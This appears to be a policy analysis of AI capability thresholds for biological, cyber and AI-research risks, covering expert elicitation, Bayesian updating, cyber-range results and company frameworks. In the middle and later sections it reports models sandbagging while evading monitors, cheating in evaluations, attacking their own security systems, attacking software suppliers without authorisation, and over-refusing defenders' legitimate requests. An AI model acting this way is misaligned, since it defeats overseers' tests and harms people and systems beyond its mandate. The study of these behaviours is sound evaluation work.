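Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and stopped before reaching a figure. The equation still applies, with harm measured in casualties instead of dollars, but none of its terms can be observed. Cyber analysts can look up how often attacks happen and what they cost, and correct their estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks have succeeded so rarely in modern times that their base rate is effectively zero. As Murray and colleagues note, the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. But analysts can't tell from it whether a model has doubled a very small chance of an attack.

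Experts could estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack instead. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent and planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. Several organisations have run exercises in which experts judge hypothetical attacks, but none has estimated every stage against an explicit baseline using a method that several companies have accepted. RAND, a research institute, found no statistically significant difference between how workable the plans of teams with and without AI were, but it scored whole plans rather than individual stages.

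Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated company network. The tests of planning are too easy for current models, and no test covers delivery. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole route, but outsiders can't repeat them. In those trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set beforehand as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 then appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

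Anterola and colleagues instead describe the threshold they would set if they had the data. A model would cross it if simulations based on expert estimates showed that the model raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a fixed factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from acquisition, preparation and delivery, the stages that now stop most attackers. This condition prevents a model from crossing the threshold merely by getting better at planning, but it is also the condition with the least evidence. They were right not to give a precise figure, because it would have relied on guesses at every term and looked more authoritative than the cyber estimate despite having less support.

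### Asking experts for the missing values

Anterola and colleagues want later versions of their calculation to replace their own values with expert estimates. SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a method for this, and Murray and colleagues set it out in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that combine an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
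3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
4. Choose tests that indicate what a model can do.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total risk.

In the fifth step, experts might read a description of a hacking task and imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would complete, say, one stage of a ransomware attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers as a group before revising them individually.

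A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It draws one plausible value for each quantity from a single expert's estimates, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a range of possible harm for each level of test performance. A regulator with a limit on risk could then set the capability threshold at the lowest test score whose estimated harm exceeds the limit. Anterola and colleagues' calculation doesn't include a simulation like this, so it gives a single total without a range that reflects all its uncertain inputs together.

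Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because it alone required up to 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a Claude model to answer as five different imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

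The AI's probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the AI's. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI's estimates implied that giving attackers the best models of late 2025 would reduce the harm. The researchers attribute this partly to the AI's prediction that such tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in its answers. The estimates for attackers without AI included a small chance of very large losses, but the AI's ranges for attackers with AI often left that chance out, which lowered the average.

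The human estimates have the opposite problem. A minority of very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the simulated results. Suppose eight experts think a model would add $10 million of harm a year and a ninth thinks it would add $1 billion. The average is $120 million, but the median is $10 million. If the limit is $100 million, the model is too dangerous judged by the average but well within the limit judged by the median. A regulator should decide which measure to use before seeing the estimates. The average suits a regulator who worries most about rare disasters, though it gives a single alarmed expert a great deal of influence.

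The choice of tests is another weakness. The study used two sets of hacking tasks, neither of which measures how well a model deceives people, yet current AI increased the estimated risk most in the phishing scenario. The tests also become outdated quickly. The best model the researchers considered solved 55% of the tasks in one set, Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because models were solving about 93% of it. The study's researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when they describe risks with words like "significant" and "moderate".

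### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

Most company thresholds have no probabilities to update. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises them for treating a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. A few contain numbers, but these measure an attacker's costs or time rather than the chance of harm. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key hacking tasks, which the company later removed.

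Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which quantities influence which. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states. When new evidence changes the probability at one node, the network recalculates the others. SaferAI's cyber study also uses such networks, starting from test scores. Jackson and colleagues want to add evidence from real incidents, attackers' behaviour and the state of defences.

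Their white paper sketches a network for phishing but doesn't fill in the numbers. An invented example shows how one would work. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can run phishing campaigns as well as human experts. If it can, 54% of the people who receive its emails will click a link, and if it can't, 12% will. Those two rates come from an experiment cited in the white paper, which compared AI-written phishing with ordinary phishing. Email filters stop 90% of the messages, and the regulator has set a threshold at a 3% chance that any given email gets through and gets a click.

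Testers then report that the model passed a phishing test. A capable model would pass 80% of the time, and a less capable one would pass 20% of the time by luck. The chance that the model is capable and passes is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that it isn't capable but passes anyway is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The result therefore raises the chance that the model is capable from 30% to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%.

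| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model matches human experts | 30% | 63% |
| Chance of a click on a delivered email | 24.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance that an email gets through the filter and gets a click | 2.5% | 3.9% |

One test result has taken the estimate over the threshold, even though the regulator is still far from sure what the model can do. Better defences could bring it back under. In the same phishing experiment, an older Claude model detected 97.25% of the phishing emails. If filters everywhere worked that well, the estimate would fall to 1.1%, and it would be only 1.5% even for a model certain to match human experts. A regulator could see from the network that improving the filters would therefore do more than restricting this model.

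Larger networks are much harder to build. A node with ten influences, each either present or absent, needs up to 1,024 probabilities. Few of these would come from data, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated ones, as Jackson and colleagues point out in a later workshop paper. They also find no consensus on which AI risk modelling methods are state of the art, although the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to use such methods. A network also needs regular updates, because attackers and defenders change their methods, which can make the arrows wrong as well as the probabilities.

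For now, the weakest step is converting a test result into a probability. According to the white paper, no standard method exists for doing this. In the phishing example, the final figure depends on how often a less capable model would pass the test. If that happened 50% of the time instead of 20%, the same result would raise the figure only to 2.9%, just under the threshold. Regulators would therefore need to set such error rates before testing begins. Otherwise a company could choose the rate after seeing the result, and so decide whether its model had crossed the threshold.

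## Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

One version of OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can automate a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets". To test for this, an evaluator must choose a target, define a successful attack, and decide how many attempts the model gets, how much computing power it may use and how often it has to succeed. Each of these choices can change whether the model is judged to have crossed the threshold.

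### From wording to test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a two-stage procedure. Models first take automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model is above or below the threshold, or ask for a slower investigation by human experts or outside testers. The committee doesn't have to follow the scores, because it also considers how sound the tests were. This discretion is sensible while tests are unreliable, but it means that outsiders can't tell from a model's scores alone whether it has crossed the threshold.

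Many automated tests are benchmarks, sets of tasks whose answers a computer can check. In cybersecurity these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran such exercises on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. Benchmarks cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but each exercise tests only a few skills, while a real attack can take dozens of steps. A model with an independent 73% chance of completing each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 4% of the time.

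Cyber ranges are simulated networks of computers, services and security flaws. AISI uses them to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. Experts can also set a model to work on real software, such as a browser or an operating system, and judge what it finds. This method comes closest to testing what most cyber thresholds describe, but it is slow, and outsiders can rarely repeat it.

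### Getting the most out of a model

A capability threshold concerns what an attacker could achieve with a model, so testers need to try at least as hard as an attacker would, an effort called elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its testers may also need to fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.

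Supporting software can matter as much as the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that when the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. Other models then did about as well when given a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. A regulator who had set a threshold using the first ranking would have restricted one model and cleared others that could do much the same with a harness.

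The computing budget also changes the result. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on one cyber range when the budget rises from 10 million tokens to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. A threshold based on a test therefore has to specify the budget, and dollars might work better than tokens because attackers can afford more tokens as models get cheaper to run.

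A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its Astra model reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform without them noticing. This shows that the monitors might miss sandbagging, but not that Astra does it unprompted. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find a way around sandbagging or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do.

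Cheating has the opposite effect, since a model that finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked gets a score it hasn't earned. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. (Getting round a test's restrictions is also a hacking skill, which makes some of these scores hard to interpret.)

OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, so it makes sense to start safeguards below the threshold. The size of the margin depends partly on how often the developer tests. Suppose a threshold covers models that can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and a developer tests every six months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow about 2.4-fold between tests, so safeguards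 should start when a model can complete tasks that take an expert about 3.3 hours. Even this margin might have been too small that spring, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both substantially exceeded the trend.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. A saturated test can show that a new model is at least as good as the last one, but not whether it is twice as good. This is why Anterola and colleagues rejected the Cybench benchmark. AISI's shorter tasks are also close to saturation. Even with the low token limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them.

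If a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training, which is called contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write programs that exploit known security flaws. Because Astra might have read about those flaws, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. The score fell to 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

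Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. But the 39% is probably the better guide to how well Astra could exploit a flaw it had never seen. During this test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, an ability that a score on known flaws would not measure.

Two results from the same benchmark may not be comparable. Anterola and colleagues report a top success rate of about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, using its own test setup on a subset of the tasks. A legal threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would mean little unless the law also specified the tasks and the setup.

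### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine groups, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another.

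In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens. The table shows results for later models, which had a budget of 100 million tokens. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result.

| Model | Released | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
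| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

OpenAI's own document for GPT-5.5 reports two complete attacks in ten attempts, which gives a confidence interval of 3% to 56%. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had got stuck, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more capable without renaming it, so a threshold decision based on the earlier version may no longer hold.

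The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of complete attacks. Opus 4.6 completed the attack in zero of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but both results are compatible with a true rate of 20%, so the two models could have been equally good. The step counts make that much less likely.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The test network, The Last Ones, has no defenders watching for intruders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

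### Safeguards at the first complete attack

Anterola and colleagues propose using the test The Last Ones to set a minimum threshold for all companies. A model would need stronger safeguards once the rate at which it completed the test's attack was distinguishable from zero, using 100 million tokens, a fixed test setup and a number of attempts chosen in advance. Harder tests would set higher thresholds for models that find unknown flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended networks. They prefer a yes-or-no rule at the lowest level because any percentage would be easier to dispute, and because no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

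The rule also applies only if the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard interval calculated from successes and failures, is above zero. This condition is meant to stop the decision from depending on one lucky run, but it is equivalent to requiring at least one success. A model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed, so a single success rules out zero no matter how many other attempts fail. One success in ten gives an interval of about 0.3% to 45%, and even one success in a thousand gives a lower end above zero.

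It can also miss capable models. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for models that never completed the attack, but a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%. The next table shows how often three possible rules would apply to models with different true success rates, if attempts are independent.

| True success rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 1 success in 50 | At least 3 successes in 10 |
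|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 32% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring three successes in ten attempts would raise the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate above 5% and nearly eliminate the chance that a weak model crosses the threshold by luck. But it would miss a model with a 20% success rate about two times in three. If one success is enough to cross the threshold, increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 50 makes the rule much stricter, because even a model that rarely succeeds is more likely to do so at least once. Whoever chooses the number of attempts is therefore in effect choosing the threshold.

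A model that succeeds only by luck may still need safeguards, because attackers can be lucky too. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt costs $100, an attacker will spend an average of $10,000 per success, assuming the failures don't alert anyone. A better reason to doubt a single success is that the model may have cheated or exploited a mistake in the test. Extra attempts won't reveal a mistake that is there every time, but someone who reads the record of the successful run may notice it. A regulator could therefore keep the proposed rule, state it simply as one success in a fixed number of attempts, and require testers to check that the success was genuine.

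The rule would have been triggered fairly late for a precaution. OpenAI began treating its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, two months before any model completed The Last Ones. This is acceptable for a common minimum, since companies could still act earlier, but the minimum would have been laxer than at least one company's existing practice.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had models with comparable cyber abilities but different rules for handling them. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged the same number of steps on The Last Ones, and AISI counted three complete attacks for each. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed six, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the newer version were no better than GPT-5.5. The two models may differ more in particular skills. Anterola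 and colleagues cite an analysis that puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits.

OpenAI later described its pre-Astra models as High rather than Critical, so GPT-5.5 needed safeguards before its release in April. Anthropic's scaling policy required nothing comparable, because the company had removed cyberattacks from the policy two months earlier. Yet Anthropic was more cautious. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the company had held back Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking capabilities. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to the model, but CISA, the agency responsible for defending civilian government networks, did not.

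Anyone who had read only the two policies would have expected Anthropic to be the less restrictive company. A written threshold is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a company will be. The first-completion rule would have put both models over the same line, but it would have made the companies treat them alike only if it also specified the required safeguards.

### The decision on Astra

Four months later, OpenAI had to decide whether a model had reached its Critical level, which no earlier model had reached. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

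After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and began monitoring its reasoning for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent.

The 2025 framework is stricter about a model that has definitely reached the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The text doesn't make clear whether this applies to a model that only might have reached the level, and OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra. A law would need to settle whether the requirement covers such uncertain cases, because that could decide whether a company has to stop training its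 most valuable model.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Its evidence was the ExploitBench results and tests in which experts tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a user's computer as soon as the user opened a web file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control.

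These are serious abilities, but the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against only one browser and one operating system. An outside test also had mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model improved greatly on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on Irregular's hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. OpenAI could have argued that Astra didn't meet the condition as worded, but it chose the more cautious interpretation.

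OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also scans for misuse, refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and limits the most advanced cyber functions to approved users.

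OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It gave models hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But later that month, AISI found that in simulations Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model that behaves well in its developer's test can still behave badly in other situations, so a single test is weak evidence that safeguards against this danger are sufficient.

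The strongest outside evidence for the Critical rating came three months after the release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder range, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a way in for models to find, but it did not do so in this one. The models' only instruction was to take control of the Windows computers in the research department.

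GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Twelve successes in twelve attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so the result is very unlikely to be luck.

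The token budget also affected this result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of its runs would have failed under a limit of 50 million tokens.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating, because both models, given a general goal, devised and carried out a new attack on a well-protected target, as the second condition requires. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring capability, but the test didn't fully match the condition because the network had no security staff and lacked one of Windows' standard password protections. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they skipped part of an attack that the condition describes as "end-to-end".

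AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber test that AISI's chief executive had expected to last much longer than it did (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models solved the test every time, so it already can't show which model is more capable, except by how quickly and cheaply each one solved it.

### "Cannot rule out" as a legal trigger

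OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure, as Anthropic had when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. A legislator who wanted to require this of every company would have to specify how much doubt is enough. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" covers almost any model, because no number of failed attempts proves that a model can't do something.

The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that delaying a harmless model costs $50 million, and releasing a dangerous one without a delay causes $1 billion of harm that the delay would have prevented. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the delay is worthwhile on average when:

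p × $1 billion > (1 − p) × $50 million

This is true when p is above about 4.8%. A $500,000 round of extra tests that prevented the same harm would be worthwhile when p is above about 0.05%. All these amounts are invented. The same doubt can therefore justify more testing or better protection of the model's weights without justifying a ban on release.

The case for precaution is strongest for duties that are useless if they come late. It took OpenAI 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra. If it had waited for proof before tightening security, a model that could break into well-protected systems would have spent those weeks in a less secure environment. Precaution also gives companies a reason to test thoroughly, because they have to show that a model falls short of the threshold to avoid the safeguards. If safeguards started only once someone had shown that a model was dangerous, companies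 would benefit from weak tests.

False alarms also do harm, some of it to people who protect computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models were often refusing requests from many of these defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. Giving defenders special access reduces this harm but doesn't help other users. A precaution can also last indefinitely if nobody finds a way to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold, as has happened with Anthropic's models and biology.

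Saturation would make false alarms more common. Once every new model passes a test, developers cannot use it to show that a model falls below the threshold, so every new model needs safeguards whether or not it is dangerous. A precautionary law therefore depends on tests that some models still fail. Irregular's most difficult challenges might work for the Critical level, since Astra solved none of them.

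The law should also not depend on a company's statement that it can't rule something out. OpenAI made its statement publicly and voluntarily, and if such statements triggered legal duties, other companies would learn not to make them. A regulator could instead require each model to fail a specified test a fixed number of times. Ten attempts are too few for a decision this important. To bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate below 5%, a model would have to fail 72 times in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost about $12,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer, although failed runs may cost more because they often use up the whole budget.

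A model that succeeded even once would fall under provisional safeguards, starting with tighter security and restricted access. The developer and the regulator would then have a fixed period, perhaps two months, to investigate and decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. If they couldn't tell, the safeguards would stay, but the regulator would have to publish its reasons and set a date for another review.

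## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

A tester can check whether a model has broken into a network, but the danger from a model that speeds up AI research is harder to test for because faster research does no harm by itself. Anterola and colleagues concluded that they couldn't model how faster research might lead to harm, since nothing like it has happened before.

The main concern is that faster research leaves less time to deal with every other risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new generation of models appears every year and defenders need eight months to prepare for the attacks each one makes possible. They finish with four months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research, a new generation appears every six months, and the defenders fall two months further behind each time. Developers may also understand their newest models less well, which would make those models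 harder to control.

### Faster tasks and faster progress

Automated AI research means using AI to do the work of developing AI, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. A model can help with some of these tasks, replace researchers altogether, or make models improve faster overall. Evidence that a model does one of these things doesn't show that it does the others.

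Help with tasks is the easiest to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa estimates that researchers' total output has still more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

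The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. But AI could greatly speed up research before then, and METR (2026) thought Anthropic had overlooked this possibility in its February risk report.

Doubling researchers' output would not double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. In an example from Anthropic's policy, training compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which would normally take three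 years.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes more than three times as much labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. With compute fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for the increase needed is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but it implies that a company could greatly speed up its researchers and still only double its progress.

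### What the companies' thresholds require

All three leading companies have a threshold based on the rate of progress. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions below are the ones Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Company | Required acceleration | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the rate, observed or expected | Progress without significant help from AI | One year |
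| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

Anthropic adds two conditions. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic is the only one of the three companies whose wording allows a forecast to count toward the threshold.

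Anterola and colleagues show that OpenAI's fivefold figure and Anthropic's doubling can amount to the same gain. A company that works at double speed for a year makes 24 months of progress in 12, a gain of 12 months. At five times the normal speed, it makes 15 months of progress in three, also a gain of 12 months. The two are equal only if OpenAI's "several months" means three and both speeds are measured against the same baseline.

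### A common trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all companies, which a model would cross if it caused AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They apply the threshold in three steps.

They first measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Developers can add harder tests as models master the old ones, so the index should remain useful for longer than a single benchmark. Next they calculate the company's normal rate of improvement, r₀, over a fixed period. They then compare a new model with an earlier one from the same company:

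r = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between the two models

The company has crossed the threshold if r ÷ r₀ is at least 5 and the models are at least three months apart.

They tested this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier. The 16-point gain equals 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year taken from two older Claude models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

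The result is above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but it covers less than five months and relies on only four scores, which Anterola and colleagues read off a chart. The formula also doesn't test whether AI caused the speed-up.

More importantly, the fivefold trigger misses slower acceleration, however long it lasts. A company that improved at double speed for five years would gain five extra years of progress without reaching the trigger. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding of the companies' thresholds so that every company could accept it. A regulator could instead measure the accumulated gain and act when a company makes 12 months more progress than normal within any 12-month period. That rule would cover both a year at double speed and three months at five times the normal speed.

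### Baselines, compute and delay

The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's scores rose by 8 points a year until 2023 and by 16 in 2024. If they now rise by 40 a year, that is five times the rate up to 2023 but only 2.5 times the rate in 2024. Researchers also disagree about when progress sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration at about the time reasoning models appeared, but one of its four measures showed none.

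Anthropic's policy once used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The current version also compares progress with the fastest extended period the company has observed without significant help from AI, which makes the threshold harder to reach. This is defensible because an unusually good year of ordinary research shouldn't count as automation. But the baseline must stay fixed once chosen. If a company's pace rose by 50% every year and the regulator always compared it with the previous year, the ratio would stay at 1.5 while the pace grew more than sevenfold in five years.

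An industry-wide index of capabilities could also show acceleration when a faster company takes the lead, even if no company has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases.

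Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the company's use of compute has risen above trend, but they argue that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever the cause. They are right about preparing for other risks, because defenders have equally little time in both cases. The cause matters more for predicting future progress, because money and electricity limit growth in compute, while AI that improves AI research could help build a model that improves it further. A regulator could therefore begin defensive preparations based on the rate of progress alone, but require evidence that AI is the cause before restricting the research.

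The formula is also slow, because it measures progress made before the newest model was available to help. At five times the normal pace, a company would make 15 months of normal progress in the three months needed to trigger the threshold, and another ten if a regulator took two months to confirm the result. Delaying a release could hide the speed-up for longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator would need the scores of models in internal use and the dates staff first had access to those models.

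Some signals are available earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. A sudden rise in AI's share of research would be a good reason to investigate, but it can't replace a measure of progress, just as eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research.

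### How fast Anthropic was improving in 2026

The best evidence on a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff reviewed internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

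Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

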